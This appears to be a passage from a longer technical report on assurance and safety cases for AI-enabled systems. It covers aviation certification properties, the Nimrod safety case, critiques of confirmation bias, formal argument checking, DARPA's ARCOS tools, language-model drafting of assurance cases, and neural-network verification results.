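The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA have been considering a more compact argument for software that existing aviation standards do not suit. It has three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
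- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applied the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assumed the system would need aviation's strictest level of design assurance.

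Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements to see which parts are unneeded. Paul and colleagues instead tried to identify every way the component could fail and to show that each is addressed by a requirement, which may apply to the component itself or to equipment that uses its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

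That check would not catch three networks making the same mistake. The team used an existing network trained on simulated images of one runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. If darkness misled all three networks in a similar way, their estimates would agree and the flight management system would raise no alarm. The supply vehicle's assurance case has the same weakness.

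Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that they have identified every failure. Their arguments are also generic, so a manufacturer would still have to supply evidence for each premise.

### One argument for several reviews

Separate reviews of the same system can miss problems that none of them covers. Security testers might search the supply vehicle's software for known weaknesses, and the safety board might confirm that the brakes are reliable. Both could then approve the vehicle without checking whether a printed pattern can make the detector overlook a person.

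*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing these reviews together in one assurance case. The team came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The assurance case's top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The claim covers usefulness as well as safety, so a supply vehicle that hit nobody because it never left the depot would not meet it.

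The process has three phases, and a programme can return to an earlier one when it finds a problem:

1. **Prepare for assurance.** The developers describe the mission, the system and its AI components. They divide the top claim into sub-claims, decide what evidence each needs and who will review it, and plan how to monitor the system in service.
2. **Establish assurance.** They test and analyse the system, fix problems and check the fixes, adding the results to the case as they go. This continues until the reviewers accept the top-level claim.
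3. **Maintain assurance.** Once the system is in service, its operators and developers watch for changes in performance, investigate incidents and control which versions are in use. They reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

Safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps, security specialists about threats and vulnerabilities, and lawyers about compliance with rules such as Directive 3000.09. The combined case uses the results of all their reviews as evidence for the same top claim. For example, the sub-claim that an enemy cannot easily hide people from the detector would need both the results of the security testers' attacks and the safety engineers' analysis of what happens when an attack works.

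Kapusta and colleagues expect the framework to save time, mainly by making the requirements clearer but also by letting several offices use the same test results. They do not measure the saving. The framework leaves each programme to choose its test methods, assign roles and set the acceptable level of risk. If the safety and security reviewers disagreed about the supply vehicle, the programme would need its own way to settle the dispute.

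### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a military safety case involved a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, according to an extract from the official inquiry in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to another extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

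Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that 40% of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

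Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were long and hard to read, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. He also warned that GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, can make a weak argument look convincing.

He still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. But he proposed renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and nobody should start by assuming that a system is safe. He also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write short cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For the supply vehicle, this would mean consulting the drivers who know where soldiers sleep.

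### Confirmation bias and bad reasoning

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, a tendency called confirmation bias. A message in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* adds that reviewers have the same bias and that regulators may lack the expertise to judge a new argument for every system.

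Leveson preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience, and wrote in *NYTimes* (2014) that engineers who must follow a specific process do not get to choose what information to give the regulator. This argument is strong where good rules exist but weaker for a learned detector, because the US military's software rules require code analysis that reveals little about a neural network, and there are few past accidents from which to write better rules. Engineers following a fixed process can also overlook a hazard because they expect the system to be safe.

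Leveson's paper also stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". The comparison does not show that safety cases caused the difference, because offshore drilling is dangerous however it is regulated.

Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes research suggesting that keeping the bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. An army could reduce its effect by paying a separate team to find ways the supply vehicle might kill someone and judging that team on the faults it finds.

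Reviewers have also found bad reasoning in real safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently read three safety cases. These covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a store for radioactive waste in Switzerland, and the whole of Europe's air traffic system.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Combined total |
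|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of the three supposed fallacies in the waste case was valid reasoning.)

A common fault in the aircraft separation case was evidence that did not support the claim. The argument that the design of the pilots' training was valid had four premises, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The argument in the European airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it left out what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to another. An engineer would make a similar mistake by testing the detector and the radar guard separately and concluding that they are safe together.

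The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the aircraft separation case. This was partly because reviewer A stopped marking one that kept recurring, but it also suggests that a single reviewer can miss many fallacies. The sample was only three cases, two of them preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. A fallacy in an argument also does not mean that the system is unsafe. To help other reviewers, the team compiled a list of 33 fallacies, including relying on samples that are too small and giving figures more precise than the evidence allows.

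### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues found very little research that tested whether money spent on a safety case would have done more good elsewhere. The main study they cite, by Rinehart, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Success stories from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan (2016) describes safety cases as accepted practice in several dangerous industries but notes criticism that evidence of their effectiveness is lacking.

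A good test of whether assurance cases reduce accidents would be difficult to run. An army would have to develop similar vehicles with and without assurance cases, then compare their accidents, which might be too rare to reveal a difference. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and few organisations would pay to do the same safety work twice. Most other safety methods are also hard to test, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer them.

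A more practical experiment would be to plant known faults in a vehicle's design and give the same file to several teams. Some teams would build an assurance case, while others would spend the same number of hours on extra testing or a standard checklist. The army could then compare how many faults each group found. This would show whether writing the argument helps people notice danger, though it would not measure lives saved.

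Habli and colleagues also ask how safety cases help, when they do. The manual effort of building an argument, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may help engineers understand their system better. If so, automating the work could remove some of the benefit.

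## How an assurance argument can be made formal and checked

Software can do some of the checking if engineers write their argument in a form that a computer can process. Safety engineers use "formal" to describe a structured diagram, an argument written in logic, or a mathematical proof about the system.

A GSN or CAE diagram has rules about which boxes can connect to which, and a program can enforce them. But the boxes contain ordinary English, which these rules don't cover, so a diagram could obey every rule and still use irrelevant evidence to conclude that the supply vehicle is safe.

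A mathematical proof about the system usually covers one property of one part, such as how the braking software responds to a detection. Like a test report, the proof is evidence, and somebody still has to argue that it matters for safety.

In a formal argument, engineers write the claims and inferences in a symbolic logic so that a computer can check whether the conclusion follows. These arguments are normally deductive, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, whereas an inductive argument only makes its conclusion likely. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) points out that an argument can be deductive without any symbols, as in the plain English "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal."

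### The stopping distance in logic

Suppose the engineers want to show that the supply vehicle stops before it reaches a person. They could start with these premises:

1. The vehicle drives at v = 10 m/s and begins to brake t = 0.5 s after a detection.
2. Its stopping distance is s = vt + v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration.
3. The ground is either dry or wet. If it is dry, a = 5 m/s², and if it is wet, a = 3 m/s².
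4. The detector reports every person in the vehicle's path when they are D = 20 m ahead.
5. If s is less than D, the vehicle stops before it reaches the person.

To check the argument, a program called a solver searches for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It quickly finds one. On wet ground s is about 21.7 metres, which is more than 20, so premise 5 does not apply and the vehicle may hit the person. The engineers had left out an assumption, and the solver's counterexample shows them which one. They can repair the argument in several ways:

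| Change to the premises | Longest stopping distance | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 m | No |
| Assume that the ground is dry | 15 m | Yes |
| Limit the speed to 9.5 m/s on wet ground | 19.8 m | Yes |
| Fit tyres that give at least 3.4 m/s² on wet ground | 19.7 m | Yes |

Assuming dry ground is the easiest change to write down, but it means that somebody has to keep the vehicle off wet roads.

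The solver takes the engineers' premise 4 as given and cannot test whether the network detects everyone at 20 metres. The same proof would pass even if the vehicle's camera lens were covered.

Premise 4 is also stronger than any trial could support. The engineers could replace it with the figures from the vehicle's safety case, one miss in 1,000 for the detector and the same for the radar guard, and try to conclude that the two together miss at most one person in a million. The solver would find another counterexample, in which the detector and the guard always miss the same people. Without a further premise, the engineers could conclude only that the two together miss at most one person in 1,000. They would have to add the safety case's weakest claim, that the guard detects the people the detector misses as reliably as it detects anyone else. The solver cannot check that claim either, but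 the engineers can no longer leave it unstated.

The solver would not detect some missing assumptions. It detected the wet road problem because premise 3 mentions wet ground, but none of the premises mentions people moving. On dry ground the vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and someone running towards it at 3 m/s would cover 7.5 metres in that time, so the vehicle would hit them before it stopped. The solver would still accept the argument, because premise 5 is true only for people who stand still and the premises don't state that restriction.

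### Reasoning steps and evidence steps

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed in 2010 that engineers formalise the parts of a safety case that suit logic and leave the rest to human reviewers. As Graydon explains, Rushby accepted that some parts are not simple deductions, because they may involve probabilities, a possibly incomplete list of hazards, or an expert's opinion. Reviewers would examine these parts and record their agreement as an axiom, a statement that the proof checker takes as true. For the supply vehicle, a reviewer might read the brake-test report and add the axiom that the vehicle decelerates at 5 m/s² on dry ground.

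Rushby hoped that this would save expert reviewers' time for the questions that need it. In 2013 he suggested that reviewers could also explore an argument by removing a premise and seeing whether the proof fails. Graydon notes that Rushby did not explain what to do when evidence might be slightly wrong. If a reviewer deletes the premise about braking at 5 m/s² on dry ground, the proof fails, but this doesn't show how much lower the figure could safely be. Lowering it gradually would show that the vehicle still stops within 20 metres at 3.4 m/s².

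Rushby later worked with Robin Bloomfield of Adelard on a method called Assurance 2.0, which builds this division into every case. *CLARISSA*, a 2023 conference paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how it works. Reasoning steps connect claims to other claims, and engineers should make them deductive. Evidence steps connect a claim to a document, and people have to judge whether the document is good enough.

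An evidence step goes from "something measured" to "something useful". In the supply vehicle's case, the engineers measured that the detector picked up 3,000 dummies in a row. The useful claim is that it misses at most one soldier in 1,000. Logic alone cannot get from the dummies to the soldiers. (Assessors can express the strength of the evidence as a probability.)

Making a reasoning step deductive sometimes only moves the judgement into a premise. Graydon gives an example of reasoning that most safety cases contain. The engineers argue that they looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all the ones they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. This is inductive, because they may have missed one. They can make it deductive by changing the first premise to "we have found every hazard", but then they need evidence for a much stronger claim, which would be false if nobody had thought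 of the soldier asleep in a wheel rut.

Even so, moving the judgement into the premises can be useful, because the approval board can then question each premise on a list instead of searching a long report for doubtful steps.

### The search for defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses the same five kinds of step as Bloomfield's templates for British defence, but has a stricter rule for reasoning. The sub-claims and the side claim together should guarantee the claim above them, and engineers may use an inductive step only if they have no alternative. Most of the case is still in English, so people have to judge whether many of the steps are deductive.

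The method also encourages engineers to build cases from theories, which are ready-made pieces of argument with their own justification. A theory of stopping distance might contain the formula, the conditions under which it holds, the tests it requires and the usual objections to it. Specialists could approve the theory once, and if the army then put the detector on a heavier truck, its engineers would supply the truck's speed and braking figures and show that the theory applied. This would partly address the 2015 complaint that assurance work is often not reusable.

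Engineers must also look for defeaters, mainly to counter confirmation bias. Bloomfield's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the detector misses 20 of 1,000 dummies. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true. For example, the detector may have passed its trials because the dummies wore the same uniforms as the people in the training images.

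Varadarajan and colleagues illustrate the process with an electric light. Someone argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A critic objects that the bulb may work now but soon wear out. The reply is that the bulb is an LED labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. This reply is itself a defeater of the objection. The objection and the reply both stay in the case, so that later readers with the same worry can see the answer.

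What the engineers do next depends on what they find when they investigate a defeater:

| Finding | What the engineers do | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is correct | Change the argument or the system | One splash of mud can block both the camera and the radar, so they move the radar |
| The objection is mistaken | Keep it in the case with the answer | A reviewer worries that hot brakes will weaken, but tests on a long descent show that they do not |
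| The objection is correct but minor | Accept it as a remaining risk and explain why | The radar works less well in heavy snow, which the road gets once in ten years |

The software for Assurance 2.0 traces the effects through the rest of the case and marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. Engineers can also write a counter-case, a whole argument against one of their own claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends this as another protection against confirmation bias.

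A defeater can only help if somebody thinks of it. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, point out that engineers have no structured way to search for them. They sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories to give engineers a common starting point. Such a list can remind a team of familiar problems but is less likely to suggest a new one.

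Under Assurance 2.0, a case is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Varadarajan and colleagues explain this as being confident that "we have thought of everything". The evaluators must also attest that the remaining risks are negligible, the reasoning is properly justified and the evidence is strong enough.

Taken literally, this test would be almost impossible for a learned detector to pass in wartime, because the army will certainly learn more about which people the detector misses, and may learn some of it from the enemy. The test is more realistic for a narrow claim. For example, a board might say that nothing would change its opinion of a slow vehicle with a radar guard on a dry, fenced road.

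### What DARPA's ARCOS programme produced

DARPA invited proposals in 2019 for a programme called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), for reasons that closely resemble the 2015 working group's diagnosis. According to the programme's web page, *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, the amount of evidence can overwhelm human evaluators, whose reviews may then be superficial, incomplete or far too slow. Evaluators also often have to interpret vague requirements.

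ARCOS funded tools for several stages of the work. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to produce evidence while engineers design new software, from the first requirements to the analysis of the finished code. GE Aerospace and the software company Galois built RACK, a database that gathers evidence from requirements tools, code repositories and other sources. Engineers can search it and use the results in assurance arguments, as Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* explains.

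The CLARISSA project, led by Honeywell engineers, developed the tools for Assurance 2.0. Engineers label each claim with an object, a property and an environment. For example, "The vehicle stops within 20 metres on dry ground" would become something like claim(vehicle, stops_within_20m, dry_ground). The software translates the whole assurance case into a logic program, turning the evidence into facts and the argument steps into rules.

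The program can report missing evidence, unanswered defeaters, contradictory definitions, and theories applied to the wrong kind of object. Engineers can add their own rules, for example that every set of test cases needs a report on how much of the code it covers. A suitable rule could also catch someone using a brake test on dry ground to support a claim about all weather, because the labels would not match.

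Varadarajan and colleagues tried the tools on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones and other aircraft. Their case that its software was fit for autonomous surveillance flights within a fixed boundary was based on a version of the three overarching properties. It used four theories, including one for tools that analyse code without running it. Most of the defeaters they recorded concerned inadequate justifications or a lack of evidence. The example shows that engineers can use the tools on a realistic case. They do not report how long this took or whether the tools found faults that human reviewers would have missed.

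Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* reports that DARPA planned a separate strand of work to measure ARCOS's progress. But there also appear to be no public figures for the programme as a whole on how much time its tools save, or on how often their results agree with those of experienced certifiers. C4ISRNet's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024) reports that a DARPA official, Bishop, called the capability viable. ARCOS now seems to be over. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* describes it in the past tense and announces a website that keeps its tools available.

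Lockheed Martin has begun to use assurance case technology in production. In *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk, Traub describes ArcCert, a set of tools that collects evidence and builds assurance cases while the company's aircraft software is still in development. Pilot projects used it for certification against the software standard DO-178 and the military airworthiness handbook. Users reported that preparing for certification took less time and effort. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the company that makes the tools, and the summary gives no figures. The savings seem to come mostly from gathering documents automatically, not from checking logic.

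At the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon is working on a strategy to bring DARPA's formal methods into ordinary programmes. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from the department's research office, lists three obstacles: a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, and a lack of clear policy. A proposed set of five levels would let programmes start with simple methods and add stricter ones. ARCOS tools appear at the lowest level, which requires an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture, and at the highest, which requires proofs that software is correct and secure. No level requires a contractor to deliver a machine-checked assurance argument.

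### Assembling a case from design data

Engineers change a design many times, and a hand-written assurance case can easily become out of date. In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) proposed generating the case from a model of the system's architecture instead. Engineers write logical rules that state what each claim requires, and the tool applies them to the model and to the results of other analyses. For the supply vehicle, one rule might require the camera and the radar guard to have separate power supplies. If a designer later connected both to the same battery to save weight, the tool could no longer derive the claim that they fail independently.

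Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, applied a similar idea to a radio-controlled car that has to brake before it hits the car in front. Their tool starts with the top claim and searches a table of evidence for direct support. If it finds none, it uses the design data to split the claim into smaller ones and searches for evidence for those. It can also reuse evidence found for another branch. The table records the conditions in which each part works. For example, the camera performed best in even lighting, and the laser scanner had a range of 12 metres.

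People still did much of the work that required judgement. They gathered the evidence, decided when it was sufficient, and translated the top claim into a formula by hand. Mistakes can easily get in during that translation. The paper's text requires the distance between the cars to stay above a safe minimum, but the inequality in the published formula is the wrong way round. This is probably a slip, and a human reader can see what the formula should be, but a program would have used it as written.

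*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects mathematical proofs to an assurance case. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold, and stops to wait for recovery if the radiation passes a higher one. One tool checks that a model of the robot follows these rules, and another, PRISM, calculates the probabilities of different outcomes.

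A plug-in turns the PRISM properties and results into part of a GSN diagram and regenerates that part whenever they change. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand. The researchers also plan to update the assurance case while the robot is working and after modifications, but they have built only the part for the design stage. Their software keeps the diagram consistent with the probability calculations, but a reviewer still has to check that the claims in the diagram follow from one another.

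### Language models as drafters and checkers

Language models can draft an assurance case from documents not organised for the purpose. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wildfire monitoring system that must comply with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The model wrote 70 cases. For each one, it started with a legal requirement, searched the company's technical files, and produced claims, arguments and evidence in a fixed format.

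Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 49 (about 14%) had no link to a source document. The researchers suggest that the missing links can reveal gaps in the company's documentation. They also stress that a link shows only where a piece of evidence came from. The evidence itself could be wrong or have little to do with the claim it is meant to support.

A second, smaller model was trained to check whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test contained at most 30 pairs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%. The training examples also included many pairs in which the evidence belonged to an unrelated claim. Spotting these is easier than noticing that a brake test on dry ground does not support a claim about wet ground.

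A manager from the company rated how well the words the checker relied on explained its decisions, giving an average score of 3.06 out of 5.

These error rates are for fairly small models, which the company could run on its own computers to keep its documents confidential. Larger models would probably do better. An army must also keep its secret test reports confidential, so it would have to run any model on its own secure systems.

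Language models could also translate English into logic, which is one of the most laborious parts of making an argument formal. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that tools could check. Varadarajan and colleagues planned to use language models to turn English claims into CLARISSA's labels. But better translation will not make a vague standard precise. MIL-STD-882E describes an Occasional mishap in words, and the programme, not a language model, should decide what number to give it.

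### Whether formal arguments are worth the effort

Graydon's main objection was that researchers had asserted the benefits of formal arguments without showing them. Graydon searched four digital libraries and selected 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance or similar arguments. Six stated or implied that automatic checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. None gave substantial evidence that there was a problem for formalisation to solve, either.

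A computer can detect a formal fallacy, which is a mistake in an argument's structure, such as "if the ground is dry, the vehicle stops in time; it stopped in time, so the ground was dry". An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. For example, Graydon wrote a short program with the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The program derived the conclusion that Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river.

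The same thing could happen with the word "dry" in the supply vehicle's case. The engineers who tested the brakes meant that the road surface was dry. The people who run the vehicle might mean that it is not raining, and stop it only during a shower. The road could stay wet for hours after the rain. If both groups' premises use the symbol *dry*, a checker will accept the argument, and the vehicle will drive at full speed on a wet road.

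Graydon then looked at the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety cases. In 16 of them, the reasons given did not suit the claim, and ten involved ambiguous language. None was strictly a formal fallacy. This is the strongest evidence against relying on automatic checking, although three cases are a small sample. Nobody had measured how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies.

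Rushby had already called his proposals speculative and asked for experiments to see whether formalisation helps. He was optimistic because automatic provers had found subtle mistakes in his own mathematical proofs. But proofs about software are more intricate than most safety arguments, so similar mistakes may be less common in safety cases.

Writing an argument in logic makes people state premises they would otherwise leave out. For example, a checker would not accept that European airspace is safe because each region is, unless the engineers added a premise about flights that cross between regions. Graydon rightly objects that they could add a false premise and the checker would accept it, but a reviewer is more likely to question a false premise that is written down than one that is left unstated.

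Graydon's survey includes some evidence on how engineers react to formal assurance arguments. Haley and colleagues divided arguments about computer security into a formal outer part and an informal inner part. The formal part showed which assumptions the system's security depended on, and the informal part examined those assumptions. Some of their industrial partners did not see the point of the formal part and wanted to go straight to the assumptions.

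Developments since 2015 have not settled the question. In the ArduCopter case, most defeaters concerned weak justifications and missing evidence, which fits Graydon's view that the serious problems are usually informal. ArcCert's users reported savings, but these could come from keeping the evidence in one place, which an army could do without writing any inferences in formal logic.

Graydon suggested several experiments that would give a clearer answer. One group of volunteers could look for both formal and informal fallacies in an argument, while another looked only for informal ones, as if a computer had already checked for the formal ones. The difference in time would show how much work the computer saves. Researchers could also measure how long it takes to formalise an argument and how well managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors understand the formalised version.

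This last measurement matters because a formal argument could make a system less safe if fewer people can read it. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) propose machine-checked assurance cases but acknowledge that such cases are mainly for people. CLARISSA is meant to serve both people and computers by keeping the English text and adding a logical version. The drivers who know where soldiers sleep would read the English and the computer would check the logic, so somebody has to make sure that the two versions mean the same thing.

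## Proofs about neural networks and run-time safety limits as evidence

A computer can check what follows from a premise such as "the detector misses at most one person in 1,000", but somebody still has to supply evidence for the premise. One way is to run trials and count the misses. Engineers can also try to prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated region, or add a run-time guard and prove that the vehicle stays safe even when the network gives a bad command. These proofs don't depend on the number of trials, but they rest on assumptions that only trials can check.

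### Proving a limit on a small network

Suppose a tiny network sets the supply vehicle's speed from a single number, x, which is its distance in metres to the right of the middle of the road. (On the left, x is negative.) The network has two internal nodes. Each adds up its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Many real networks use this rule, called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

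- First node: p = max(0, 1 + x)
- Second node: q = max(0, 1 − x)
- Speed in m/s: s = 12 − p − q

The engineers want to prove that the speed does not exceed 10 m/s at any position x across a road four metres wide, from x = −2 to x = 2. They could test a few thousand positions in trials, but not the infinitely many between them.

A quick method is to find limits for each node separately. Both p and q lie between 0 and 3, so the speed must lie between 6 and 12. This range is correct but doesn't prove the claim. The speed could reach 12 only if both nodes were zero at once. That can't happen, because p is zero only when x is −1 or less and q is zero only when x is 1 or more.

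A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, can rule this out by splitting the problem according to which nodes are zero. In each case the network reduces to a simple formula:

| First node | Second node | Positions (x) | Speed | Range of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Positive | −2 to −1 | 11 + x | 9 to 10 m/s |
| Positive | Positive | −1 to 1 | 10 | 10 m/s |
| Positive | Zero | 1 to 2 | 11 − x | 9 to 10 m/s |
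| Zero | Zero | None | – | – |

The speed never exceeds 10 m/s, so the claim is proved for every position on the road. If the engineers had claimed that the speed never drops below 9.5 m/s, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x = 2, where the speed is 9 m/s.

The difficulty is that each node can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter limits as they go. For example, a node never needs splitting if its input is positive throughout the region.

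### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and needed less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks gave sensible advice.

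Each network had 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The Reluplex verifier delayed splitting nodes into active and inactive cases for as long as possible. Often, after it had split about 10% of the nodes, the tighter limits on node values resolved the rest without further splitting.

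Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two were that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they tried. On another network, it found an input where the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown a similar discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

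A third result contradicted the researchers' expectation that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks with a result. The researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice. The proof attempt exposed a requirement that was too strict, but people had to decide whether to change it or the networks.

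The proofs were also slow. One property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. By July 2026, three tools could settle every one of 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or about 94%. Its results varied widely between types of network:

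| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small-image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth the size of VGG16, but no tool proved, for any of the 45 problems, that the network would still read the sign correctly after small changes to the picture. For 36 of the problems, α,β-CROWN found a small change that would make the network misread the sign.

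The problem set closest to the supply vehicle's detector used a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The tools had to prove that the detector would still find the same object with at least one of its boxes after a small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 problems, but the images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

A certifier also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The designers of that problem set had removed most of the problems known to have a counterexample, which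 made false proofs harder to catch.

Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An output very close to a limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make the tools produce proofs that separate software can check. Until then, a programme could run two unrelated verifiers on the vehicle's own version of the network and investigate any disagreement.

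### Why "detects a person" is hard to specify

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write "close, directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each of the five inputs. The supply vehicle's detector instead receives the brightness of every pixel. Even a colour image 52 pixels square contains 8,112 numbers, and nobody has a formula that separates images with a person in them from all others, which is why engineers need to train a detector.

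Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take a labelled picture, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. In the vision-transformer problems, each colour value could change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Such a proof could show that slight sensor noise won't hide a soldier the detector has found in a particular photograph. It wouldn't cover the same soldier lying down, because many pixels would change by far more.

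Engineers can define the changes in physical terms, but the regions are still small. One set of problems in the competition concerned a camera that moves or turns slightly indoors. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but a typical movement was a hundredth of a millimetre, which the supply vehicle travels in a millionth of a second at 10 m/s.

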